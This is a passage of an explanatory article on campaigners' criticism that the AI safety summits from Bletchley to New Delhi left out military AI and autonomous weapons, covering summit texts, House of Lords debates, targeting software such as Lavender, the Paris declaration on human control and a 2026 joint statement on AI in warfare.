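# How campaigners criticized the AI safety summits for leaving out military AI

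## What did the first AI summits cover, and who was campaigning against autonomous weapons?

At the AI safety summits, governments, technology companies and invited researchers discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and, increasingly, its benefits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain ran the second in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The later summits continued the series, though only the Bletchley meeting had "safety" in its official name.

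During the same years, several organizations pressed governments for a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets. Some of them objected that leaders were discussing the dangers of AI but leaving out its use in war. Whether that objection was fair depends largely on what the hosts left out, because people use "military AI" to mean very different things.

### Autonomous weapons, targeting support and military AI

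An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One example, which navies have used for decades, is the gun that defends a warship against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer classifies it as a threat, and the gun fires, too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot.

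AI targeting support software proposes or ranks targets, but a human approves the strike, so it is not an autonomous weapon, however little time that person spends on the decision. Press reports say the Israeli military has used one such program, Lavender, in Gaza. According to those reports, Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and officers then decided whether to attack. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cited Lavender as a warning of what AI does in wartime when regulation is weak.

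Military AI is the broadest term and covers any use of AI by armed forces, including intelligence, logistics and planning. In 2021, British soldiers on exercise in Estonia tried out a machine-learning program that processed complex data to speed up their planning but had no role in firing weapons. The UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) describes the trial.

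A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender. Similarly, a summit could hold a session on how armies use AI for planning without mentioning autonomous weapons, or it could leave out military AI altogether. Saying that a summit ignored military AI is therefore a broader criticism than saying it ignored autonomous weapons. A single sentence about military AI in a communiqué may be enough to refute the broader criticism without refuting the narrower one.

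Governments also disagree on how to define an autonomous weapon. Vincent Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that the chair of UN talks proposed a definition in 2023 that was very close to the one above. It was the most common working definition, but China and Russia opposed it. Britain has declined to adopt any definition. When a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt one, the UK government replied that people in the debate tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called a threat to British defense interests.

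The refusal affects which weapons count as autonomous. In a submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, the UK government stated that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning weapons that operate "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility". Under that wording, a weapon that finds and hits its own target would seem not to count, so long as people were suitably involved in designing, testing and launching it. It would count under the Lords committee's definition, which depends on what the weapon can do after activation.

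### What the Bletchley hosts announced

The declared subject of the Bletchley summit was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023 these were mainly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction last updated the day before the meeting, named two risks for the summit to focus on. One was misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against its builders' values and intentions. A press release a week earlier, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, listed the same two risks and added discussions of frontier AI's effects on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and online safety.

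Neither text contains the words "military", "defence" or "armed forces", or any other wording on defense. The British government therefore did not expressly exclude military AI from the summit, but it chose a subject that did not cover it.

Military uses of AI fell outside the UK summit's scope mainly because the hosts were concerned with misuse by groups other than governments. The summit's introduction set the aim of combating "misuse of models by non-state actors", and the press release used the same phrase. A cyberattack using a model was therefore in scope if a terrorist group carried it out, but not if a government did. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed that the cybersecurity discussion seemed to stop at non-state actors, whereas much of the worry in Washington was about China. Britain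 had worked hard to get China to attend, and Frank thought a dispute between rivals would have fit poorly with that effort.

The other possible explanation is that many autonomous weapons run on narrow software built for one job, and a summit on general-purpose models would naturally leave them out. But the government's introduction also allowed for "specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities", and it described AI safety as the prevention of harm from AI, including physical harm, to individuals, groups or whole nations. A weapon that picks its own targets fits that description.

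The introduction also listed forums where governments were already working on other AI risks: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. It did not list the two forums that deal with AI in war, although Britain took part in both.

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but they decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a separate series of intergovernmental summits that covers many military uses of AI besides autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley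 summit.

Boulanin describes the result as a division of labor, in which REAIM covered the risks of military AI and the AI Safety Summit covered the dangers that civilian AI could pose to peace and security. That is a reasonable account of how things turned out, but the British hosts did not give it beforehand as a reason for leaving out military AI.

### What the Bletchley texts contain

About 150 people attended the AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included the United States and China, as well as Israel and Ukraine, which were both at war at the time. The declaration does not mention weapons, armed forces or defense. The signatories wrote that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.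 The declaration mentions peace once, in the opening sentence, as something AI could enhance.

On the first day the delegates divided into eight roundtables, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries. The only weapons they mention are biological and chemical. The roundtable on misuse concluded that models of the GPT-4 generation made it slightly easier for "less sophisticated bad actors" to design such weapons or to mount cyberattacks. None of the summaries mentions armed forces. The summary of the roundtable on loss of control, which Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired, includes the line "There are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". It gives no example of such a decision, but opponents of autonomous weapons have built their case on the same idea, and for them the obvious example is the decision to kill.

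Officials had also prepared a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which sorts the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It mentions military systems in passing, near the end, where it says that losing control of an AI would be catastrophic only if the AI had some hold over important systems, "such as military or financial systems". The paper treats the military as something a runaway AI might get into, and does not discuss the fact that governments were already deliberately putting AI into their armed forces.

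The only direct statement on military AI came after the summit, in a document published by the UK government. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "the use of AI for military purposes" as a further risk that participants noted, but adds that it was "not the main subject of discussion on either day". It also says that Britain and other nations welcomed the REAIM summit held that February. It does not say who raised military AI at Bletchley or how long the discussion lasted. A month later, the Lords committee wrote that the summit "did not cover defence", in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted. That is accurate about the agenda and the Declaration but slightly overstated about the discussions, since someone did raise military AI.

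The British government later connected the Bletchley summit with defense. The Lords committee had asked it to apply the Declaration's principles to military AI, and in February 2024 the government replied that they were "well aligned" with its existing ethical principles for defense. It also promised to look at ways of applying them more explicitly. In its UN submission on autonomous weapons, the government went further and cited the summit as evidence that Britain was leading efforts to regulate AI, although the summit had not dealt with autonomous weapons.

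### Seoul

The second summit, in Seoul, kept the focus on safety. Matt Clifford, who had been the prime minister's representative for Bletchley, told members of Parliament that the next hosts had accepted the event "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The hosts added innovation and inclusivity as themes.

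The main new step on safety was an agreement to set thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" unless somebody took precautions. A statement to Parliament, which Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate* reproduces, gave the examples of a model that could help malicious actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. These are more specific versions of Bletchley's misuse and loss of control risks, and neither covers a state's own use of AI in war. The following month Defense Priorities complained that the participants had not addressed military applications.

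South Korea, at least, almost certainly did not overlook military AI, since it had co-hosted the first REAIM summit the year before. It kept the REAIM summits separate from the AI safety summits.

### The campaigners and the treaty they want

The largest group working against autonomous weapons is Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of more than 270 organizations that began its public campaign in London in 2013. It wants a legally binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those designed to target human beings. The treaty would also set rules for all other autonomous weapons, such as limits on what they may attack, over how wide an area and for how long. A navy could keep its anti-missile gun, subject to these rules, but no army could field a drone that searches a town for people who match a sensor profile and attacks them.

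Diplomats call this the two-tiered approach, and Boulanin reports that most states in the CCW talks clearly supported it in 2023. States found it harder to agree on the rules themselves. The chair of the talks proposed that users of such a weapon should, wherever practicable, be able to stop it, switch it off or limit it in some other way. The United States and Britain objected that existing law does not require this and that the proposal held autonomous weapons to a higher standard than other weapons.

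That dispute stems from different readings of "meaningful human control". Campaigners take it to mean that a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The UK government says it is committed to the principle too, but understands it as "context-appropriate human involvement" across a weapon's whole life, from design and testing to the review after an attack. The control an operator needs at the moment of firing would then vary, with more autonomy acceptable at sea or in high-speed air defense than in a city. The government also holds that the existing law of war is enough to deal with the problem. The Lords committee was closer to the campaigners on this point and called for swift agreement on an international instrument prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the law.

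The British campaign of Stop Killer Robots brings together groups such as Article 36, which specializes in the law and policy of weapons, and the United Nations Association – UK. Drone Wars UK, which is associated with these groups, investigates armed drones and other military technology, so its work extends well beyond fully autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK gave written evidence to the Lords committee and, in *Proceed with caution* (2023), welcomed the committee's finding that the defense ministry had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with AI. The group said it had repeatedly raised the same concerns.

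The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014, is concerned with both the risks of advanced AI, which Britain chose as the subject of the Bletchley summit, and autonomous weapons, which the summit left out. In 2015 it published an open letter from AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and it has campaigned for a treaty since. It is also one of the best-known organizations warning about advanced AI in general. In March 2023 it published another open letter, asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

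## What did campaigners say about Bletchley and Seoul?

In the fall of 2023, British opponents of autonomous weapons were focused mainly on an upcoming vote at the UN General Assembly. Austria and other countries had drafted the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, which would ask the Secretary-General to gather governments' views on what to do next. Britain had not said how it would vote. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted the country to lead the world on AI regulation, and the campaigners tried to use that ambition to win Britain's support for the resolution.

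### The letters before Bletchley

Article 36 made this argument in *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* in September 2023, shortly before a defense minister was due to give evidence to the Lords committee. The group complained that the government often flaunted its commitment to leading on AI rules, and it called the resolution a key test of whether Britain would work seriously on autonomous weapons. It wanted to take the issue to the General Assembly, which includes every state and decides by majority, because Russia had used the consensus rule as an effective veto in the CCW talks in Geneva.

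*United Nations General Assembly Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) is a pair of almost identical letters that the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) sent on September 30 to Sunak and Grant Shapps, the defense secretary. Taniel Yusef, who signed them, asked the government to co-sponsor the resolution, vote for it and work toward a new international law. She argued that if Sunak wanted Britain to be an "AI governance leader", it had to keep ahead of ethical and legal developments. Yusef did not mention the Bletchley summit, which was a month away.

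A few days later the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK) and several human rights organizations sent a similar letter to the foreign secretary, James Cleverly. According to the summary in UNA-UK's *Open Letter*, they told him that a government serious about being "at the forefront of global regulation on technology" had to act through the General Assembly. The summary does not mention the summit either.

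The Foreign Office replied that it was considering the resolution seriously. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "incredible and grossly inadequate" that the government still would not state a position days before the vote. UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks* quotes both statements and is the only campaign text known to have mentioned the summit before it took place. UNA-UK wrote it on October 26, the day Sunak said in a speech about the summit that Britain had a global responsibility to address the risks of AI. UNA-UK responded that he should prove it by co-sponsoring the resolution and voting for it.

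None of these groups asked the government to put weapons on the Bletchley agenda, probably because they saw little to gain from it. They wanted a treaty, and a two-day meeting of invited governments that ended in a non-binding declaration was a poor place to start negotiating one. The General Assembly looked more promising, and Britain voted for the resolution there, which was part of what they had asked for.

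### The letter from more than 100 groups

The best-known protest against the summit came from other organizations, which objected for different reasons. On October 30, two days before the meeting opened, more than 100 groups and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaign on data and digital rights. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

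In their letter, the campaigners called the summit "a closed door event" that paid too much attention to speculation about existential risk and had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples of present harm were people being fired by an algorithm or treated unfairly over a loan because of their identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing. They also mentioned small businesses and artists losing out to large technology companies. They did not mention weapons, armed forces or war.

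Amnesty International issued its own statement on the morning the summit began. Damini Satija, who headed its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, objected to Sunak's recent promise to use AI against benefit fraud. Satija pointed to the Dutch tax authorities, whose system for detecting fraudulent child benefit claims had discriminated against applicants. The statement does not mention weapons either.

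These 100 groups were therefore not objecting to the absence of military AI from the agenda. But like the weapons campaigners who complained later, they thought the hosts were worrying about hypothetical dangers while AI was already hurting people.

### Drone Wars UK and the House of Lords

Peter Burt, a researcher at Drone Wars UK, made the most direct criticism of Bletchley by a weapons campaigner. Computer Weekly had asked for reactions to a report that the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published on December 1, 2023, a month after the summit. Burt said it was "telling" that the summit had "explicitly ruled out discussing military applications of AI", which he called "the most harmful potential uses imaginable".

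That is right in substance, but "explicitly" is an overstatement, since the government announced no such exclusion in its published descriptions of the summit. Officials may have been more explicit with campaigners in private, but Burt did not say so.

Drone Wars UK did not emphasize the point either. The Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper, also carried Burt's remark, but Drone Wars UK's own long article on the Lords report does not mention the summit. That article is mainly about human control, secrecy at the defense ministry and the need for a treaty.

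The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to which Drone Wars UK belongs, also commented on the report. It repeated the argument of the October letters that the government should support a treaty if it was serious about being at the forefront of technology regulation. The campaign did not mention Bletchley in the comment Computer Weekly quoted.

The Lords committee welcomed the Bletchley summit, noted that it left out defense, and said the government should extend the promises of the Bletchley Declaration, such as human-centric and trustworthy AI, to autonomous weapons. The first of four proposals in the committee's summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), is that Britain should lead international work on these weapons. The members thought this followed from the government's stated ambition to promote safe AI around the world.

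The committee agreed with the campaigners that the summit had left out defense, but it was not their ally. Drone Wars UK observed that its members all came from the core of the political and military establishment and were never likely to oppose new AI-based weapons. Several wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Their agreement therefore counts for more than the same remark from an opponent of the weapons.

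The Ministry of Defence replied in February 2024, rejecting a new treaty on strategic as well as legal grounds. It argued that adversaries would use international agreements to hold back legitimate British research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. The committee had not asked why Bletchley left out defense, and the ministry did not explain. It promised to work with the new AI Safety Institute on threats from frontier AI.

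Drone Wars UK, in *Proceed in Harmony*, called the reply a public relations document and noted that the ministry listed Israel as a partner on responsible military AI while press reports described the Israeli military using machine learning to choose targets in Gaza. In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objected to the ministry's emphasis on responsibility, arguing that the word had become a substitute for ethics and let Western governments set themselves apart from China and Russia while dismissing criticism. Neither Drone Wars UK nor Schwarz mentioned the summit again.

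### The April 2024 debate

The House of Lords debated the report on April 19, 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. Three members said that Bletchley left out defense or weapons, according to the debate transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, repeated its finding. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, called the summit a great success "although it did not involve defence and many other issues".

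Baroness Hodgson, a Conservative who had sat on the committee, went further. She congratulated the government on the summit, said she understood that weapon systems had not been part of the conversation, and hoped they would be "at future summits". Of the people quoted here, she came closest to asking for weapons to be on the agenda of the AI safety summits, which is what people often suppose the campaigners wanted.

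The Earl of Minto, replying as defense minister, did not address her request. He said a treaty on autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries" and that the main safeguard was human involvement rather than any document.

Some members thought the committee had been too cautious. Lord Houghton said Britain would be "mad not to proceed" with finding ways to exploit AI in weapons. Earl Attlee thought a ban would be hard to keep because both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can choose its own target still works without the link. He argued that a country fighting for survival would have to use such a drone if it had one and no treaty forbade it, and that a treaty would be hard to negotiate. If he was right, a summit session on autonomous weapons would have faced the same obstacle as the talks in Geneva.

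### Seoul and the Lavender example

There seems to be no statement on record about the Seoul summit from Stop Killer Robots, Drone Wars UK or the other British groups, although one may exist. In February 2026 the international Stop Killer Robots campaign criticized a different summit, telling leaders at the REAIM meeting in Spain that unenforceable guidelines on military AI were not enough (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

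Defense Priorities' complaint about Seoul came from Bree Megivern, a contributing fellow at the think tank. *The era of AI-generated war crimes* (Megivern, 2024) called the regulation of military AI "the elephant in the room". Defense Priorities listed the article on June 26, 2024, and the online magazine Inkstick published it in full. The think tank favors a strong American military that the government uses more sparingly, and does not campaign for disarmament.

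Megivern's evidence was the Israeli military's use of a program called Lavender, which she described using reporting by +972 Magazine and The Guardian. Before October 7, 2023, she said, the military used it under narrow criteria to look for senior members of Hamas, and officers checked each name against other intelligence. After the Hamas attack, Israel made every Hamas operative a target, whatever their rank, and widened the criteria to match. By her account, Lavender then produced a list of 37,000 people, although prewar estimates had put the number of Hamas militants at 25,000 to 30,000.

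Officers were under pressure to approve names quickly, and some spent about 20 seconds on each. If they found in that time that the target was a woman, they called off the strike. The Israeli military told reporters that Lavender was an analytical tool that did not make decisions, and that the military's operations complied with international law.

Megivern proposed writing meaningful human control into the law of war and extending the Wassenaar Arrangement to cover autonomous drones and machine-learning algorithms. The arrangement is a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and of technology with both civilian and military uses. She thought that without such rules, governments' wider efforts on AI safety would be ineffective. The Lavender example does not show this, because a government could fail to regulate targeting software and still stop terrorists from using a chatbot to design a pathogen.

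### Are military uses the most harmful?

Burt told the press that these are the most harmful uses imaginable, but gave no argument for the claim. The Bletchley hosts could have answered that a model that helped someone start a pandemic might kill more people than any drone.

Others had made a case for the claim, though. In the April debate, Lord Clement-Jones recalled a 2021 lecture in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that autonomous weapons could be scaled up to cause mass destruction. The Lords committee had been more worried about nuclear weapons. Lisvane said that if armed forces used AI in the systems that warn of an attack and transmit orders, leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis. An enemy could hack the software or corrupt its training data, and officers could mistake a statistical guess for a fact. The government replied to the committee that humans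 would always keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, but it did not agree to keep AI out of the systems around them.

The nuclear case makes Burt's claim plausible for military AI as a whole. It gives much less support to the narrower claim that autonomous weapons are the gravest danger, because the AI in an early warning system does not have to select or attack anything.

### Is military AI already causing harm?

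By 2024 campaigners had evidence for this argument, which does not depend on predicting what future models will do. Early that year, members and friends of WILPF's UK campaign addressed an *Open Letter* to Sunak and three other ministers. The letter is about Gaza and does not mention the AI safety summits. The signatories described Habsora, another Israeli program, which recommends targets. A former head of the Israeli military had said a machine produced 100 targets in one day. The signatories feared that officers faced with so many suggestions would simply follow faulty ones, a tendency known as automation bias.

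Campaigners could make this argument much more easily about Seoul than about Bletchley. Habsora became widely known only in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, and the reports on Lavender came out the following spring. By the time delegates met in Seoul, members of the House of Lords had discussed Lavender in public.

Both programs use AI to support targeting, so they are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. The WILPF letter said only that the programs raised "many of the same concerns" as autonomous weapons. It is also hard to separate the software's role in the deaths from that of the commanders. By Megivern's own account, people decided to target the lowest ranks and to hurry the checks.

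The hosts could also answer that they had chosen frontier AI as their subject, and Lavender is not frontier AI. Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* describes its techniques as much older than those behind ChatGPT, so tests of the newest models would never have covered it. A critic could reply that the subject was too narrow because it left out software that armies were already using to select people to kill.

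### Did the summit let Britain claim leadership cheaply?

The letters of 2023 imply a third complaint, that the government could win a reputation for governing AI without giving up anything on weapons. Britain's later conduct is a test of this complaint. After the General Assembly adopted the resolution, the Secretary-General asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons. The campaigners had wanted Britain to support this consultation, and Britain used its 2024 reply, *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, to explain why it opposed a treaty.

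Early in its submission, the government claims to lead on AI regulation and cites the summit as its first evidence. On the next page, it says there is "no gap" in how the law of war applies to autonomy in weapons. It recommends norms and good practice, and calls the consensus rule in Geneva crucial, arguing that any regulations would have to bind all the countries likely to build such weapons. Article 36 had said the consensus rule was the reason the talks were stuck.

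The campaigners' suspicion was well founded, because the government used a summit that had left out weapons as a credential in a debate about weapons. But the summit was one item in a list that also included the national AI strategy and the AI Safety Institute, and the government had opposed a treaty before the Bletchley summit. Nothing suggests that it would have changed its mind if weapons had been on the agenda.

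Britain also did not join when support for negotiations grew in the CCW, the forum it preferred. In September 2025, 42 states there, including France and Germany, declared that the draft rules on autonomous weapons were ready for formal negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* records that Britain did not sign.

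## Was military AI really absent from Paris and New Delhi?

By the time the Paris summit opened on February 10, 2025, Taysir Mathlouthi, the EU advocacy officer of the Palestinian digital rights organization 7amleh, was asking outright for AI summits to discuss war, which Baroness Hodgson had only hoped for. Mathlouthi's opinion article in Middle East Eye, *AI-fuelled warfare is the terrifying reality* (2025), called the lack of meaningful discussion of militarized AI "a glaring omission" and said future summits should set aside time for it.

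### The charge against Paris

Mathlouthi mainly criticized the technology companies. Citing press reports, Mathlouthi wrote that Israeli intelligence units made extensive use of Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to run surveillance systems. Google had a share in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. The Israeli military reportedly used Google's Vertex AI platform during the Gaza offensive to search huge datasets for behavior that might indicate a threat. Mathlouthi also described Lavender and a program called Where's Daddy?, which tracked people through their smartphones so that aircraft could strike them, often with their families.

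Azure and Vertex AI are ordinary commercial products with military customers, which weakens the argument that military software is too specialized for a summit on general-purpose AI. A summit that brought company executives together with heads of government was a reasonable place to ask about those customers.

The article also complained about access. 7amleh had not heard how to get an invitation, and the organizers did not answer its emails, even those asking for help with visas. Mathlouthi argued that by excluding groups that work with people under attack, the organizers also excluded the issues those groups would have raised. The article proposed binding international standards for companies' military contracts and a duty to disclose those contracts.

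Amnesty International made a similar complaint about access on the same day. In *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025), Damini Satija called civil society's part in the main program "wholly inadequate". Satija listed lethal autonomous weapons, facial recognition and the scoring of welfare claimants among the technologies already violating people's rights, and wanted regulation without exemptions for national security. The statement does not object that the summit had left out military AI.

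Other people brought up AI weapons around the time of the summit without criticizing its agenda. Stuart Russell, who was in Paris for scientific talks that week, told AFP in *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025) that it was "unfortunate" that Google had apparently retreated from its promise not to work on AI weapons.

Most of the published disappointment with Paris was about AI safety rather than military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that many critics thought France had pushed aside the dangers of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on those dangers, was not invited to present it in the official program. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the final statement, but its objection concerned AI safety, not weapons.

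### What the main program covered

France organized the Paris meeting with India and renamed it the AI Action Summit to move it away from a narrow focus on safety. According to Bruun and colleagues, the hosts framed it around how to spread AI widely and fairly, preserve freedoms and inclusivity, and make AI serve the public interest. Sixty-two states, the African Union and the European Union signed the final statement. Its six priorities include access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability, but none concerns defense.

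The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) "relates to civil applications and use of AI only", according to a note at the top, which describes this as in line with the approach of previous summits. Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK had attributed the same explicit exclusion to Bletchley.

Mathlouthi was therefore right about the main agenda. But the note applies only to the statement, and France had made separate arrangements for military AI.

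### The talks at the École Militaire

On the opening day of the Paris summit, the French defense ministry held a series of lectures and panels called Military Talks at the École Militaire, across the river from the main venue. The Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* (2025), sent to journalists a week earlier, described them as "en marge" (on the margins) of the summit. The speakers were to cover the use of AI on the battlefield, the difficulty of running models where computing power and energy are scarce, and the risks of military AI at a time of rivalry between states.

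The ministry expected military delegations, manufacturers, diplomats and academics to attend. French start-ups and manufacturers showed their products at stands beside the two auditoriums. The ministry said it wanted to exploit the full potential of AI while developing and using it responsibly.

Sofia Romansky, an analyst at the Hague think tank HCSS, spoke on one of the panels and said afterwards that civil society had taken part too. She saw the summit as mainly about civilian AI but said it "broke status quo" by dealing directly with military uses, both in these talks and in a separate declaration on weapons. Her role as a speaker may have influenced her view, but neither Bletchley nor Seoul is known to have produced anything comparable.

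Mathlouthi's claim that there was no meaningful dialogue is therefore too strong for Paris as a whole. But the talks were still far from what was called for in the article. A defense ministry ran them, suppliers exhibited at them, and the press note does not list technology companies' contracts or the war in Gaza among the topics.

### The declaration on human control

On February 11, the day after Mathlouthi's article, a group of governments issued the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems. France restated the declaration's central pledge later that year in a submission to the UN, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*. The supporters promise not to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision if it operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They also promise that humans will remain responsible for developing,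 deploying and using military AI.

Romansky counted 26 signatories, most of them European, while France put the number of supporting countries at 28, possibly because more had joined. The United States and Britain signed neither this declaration nor the main statement, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A British spokesperson said that the main statement lacked practical clarity on governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain's objection was probably different from the campaigners' complaint, though the two might sound alike, because Britain also stayed out of the only text about weapons.

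The declaration is a political promise and does not bind anyone in law. Romansky noted that neither Paris text established any concrete governance measures.

The pledge is also narrow, because few weapons operate completely outside human control. Campaigners want a treaty to ban drones that search a town for people to attack. But a government could argue that the pledge allows these drones, because an officer within a chain of command chose the area and time and ordered the launch.

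Lavender would probably fall outside the pledge as well, since a person approved each strike. The promise that humans remain responsible does cover targeting support, but it only establishes who answers for an attack and sets no minimum time for checking a name. France set a higher standard elsewhere in its submission, writing that commanders must be able to use their own judgment to check what the software proposes and reject it if necessary. An officer with 20 seconds for each target could hardly make that check.

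### Did the declaration answer the campaigners?

Campaigners wanted a treaty. A year before the Paris summit, Human Rights Watch (2024) urged France to take a leading role in securing one. In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that more than 120 states had publicly affirmed the need for a treaty, over four times as many as supported the Paris declaration.

France supported a binding treaty as well as the declaration. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the government said it supported a legally binding protocol to the CCW. States would give up weapons that operate outside any form of human control and regulate those that are partly autonomous. The Paris pledge resembles the first half of that proposal but is not legally binding. France was also one of the 42 states that declared themselves ready for negotiations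 in September 2025, so the declaration does not seem to have weakened its support for new rules.

The international Stop Killer Robots campaign seems to have made no statement about the Paris summit or the declaration. Its *Annual Report 2025* mentions neither, though it covers the campaign's work in Geneva and New York, its work with parliaments and investors, and a letter to the pope. The campaign did take a position relevant to the summits when its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, wrote that it had widened its work from autonomous weapons to targeting and decision-support systems, and that it was essential to "break down silos" between civilian and security AI.

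Van Rooijen argued that harm begins long before an attack, when somebody collects personal data without consent and feeds it into algorithms that can later pick out people as targets. If van Rooijen is right, a summit cannot deal properly with civilian AI if it ignores where the data and software end up. Van Rooijen did not direct this argument at the summits, but it is a stronger objection to the Paris note than the complaint that organizers had skipped an important topic.

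The clearest French reaction to the declaration came in July 2026, when deputies in the Assemblée nationale adopted an amendment that added a reference to it in a draft resolution calling for a binding treaty. Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Amendement N° AE2* that the commitment had to be made more precise and put into effect, with real control mechanisms and safeguards from the design of the algorithms onward. They also described it as a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons, which goes further than the wording they quoted.

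### New Delhi

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. There was some reason to expect another civilian agenda, since India had helped organize the Paris summit and supported the statement that applied only to civil uses.

India also had reservations about wording on human control. During the CCW talks in 2025, most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues name India and Israel among the states that hesitated over questions such as whether the requirement would apply at every stage from design to use. Given those doubts, India was not an obvious sponsor for a second declaration like the one in Paris.

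These grounds support only a guess about New Delhi. They do not show what the summit's program or declaration contained, or whether anyone objected, so the charge remains unproven for that summit. Stop Killer Robots issued a press release the same month, but it was about the REAIM summit in Spain.

### The joint statement of June 2026

Four months after New Delhi, many of the same organizations set out what they wanted done about military AI. *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, published by the digital rights group Access Now, is signed by Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organizations and individuals. They include Stop Killer Robots, Article 36, WILPF and 7amleh, as well as dozens of Google and OpenAI employees. The Association for Progressive Communications' copy of the text, *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, is dated June 17.

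The signatories object to AI anywhere in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. They ask technology companies to:

- refuse contracts with armed forces or armed groups that may be violating international law
- stop supplying software that generates targets or otherwise supports the targeting of people
- withhold other decision-support software from armed forces, including large language models and even for non-lethal purposes, until meaningful human control and accountability are possible

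They ask governments to stop using AI tools in targeting and to disclose how they are using AI in current wars.

These demands go well beyond the Paris declaration. The governments in Paris treated human control as the safeguard, but the signatories deny that a "human in the loop" can make today's systems acceptable, because officers who review targets at such speed may approve whatever the software suggests.

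The signatories' main new evidence was the war in Iran. Citing an NBC investigation, they wrote that Anthropic's large language model Claude and the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, were playing a role in American and Israeli attacks. The two countries had reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. The signatories acknowledged that much about the software's exact role was unclear. The number of strikes also does not show how many there would have been without it.

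Even so, the example greatly weakens the argument that frontier AI and military AI are separate subjects, because Claude, unlike Lavender, is the kind of general-purpose model that the first summit was about.

The case for a complete halt is more open to dispute. France argued in its UN submission that AI could process large amounts of data to help soldiers tell combatants from civilians and estimate the harm an attack would do. The signatories answered that in real wars AI had done the opposite, making killing faster and more destructive. Gaza and Iran are serious evidence of how two governments and their allies have used these tools, but weaker evidence that no army could use them more carefully.

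The statement does not mention the AI summits, although Access Now's web page has "AI Action Summit" above the title. The signatories addressed the companies that sell the software and the governments that use it, and did not ask for a place on the next summit's agenda.

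## Why did others want weapons kept off the agenda, and did the other forums deliver?

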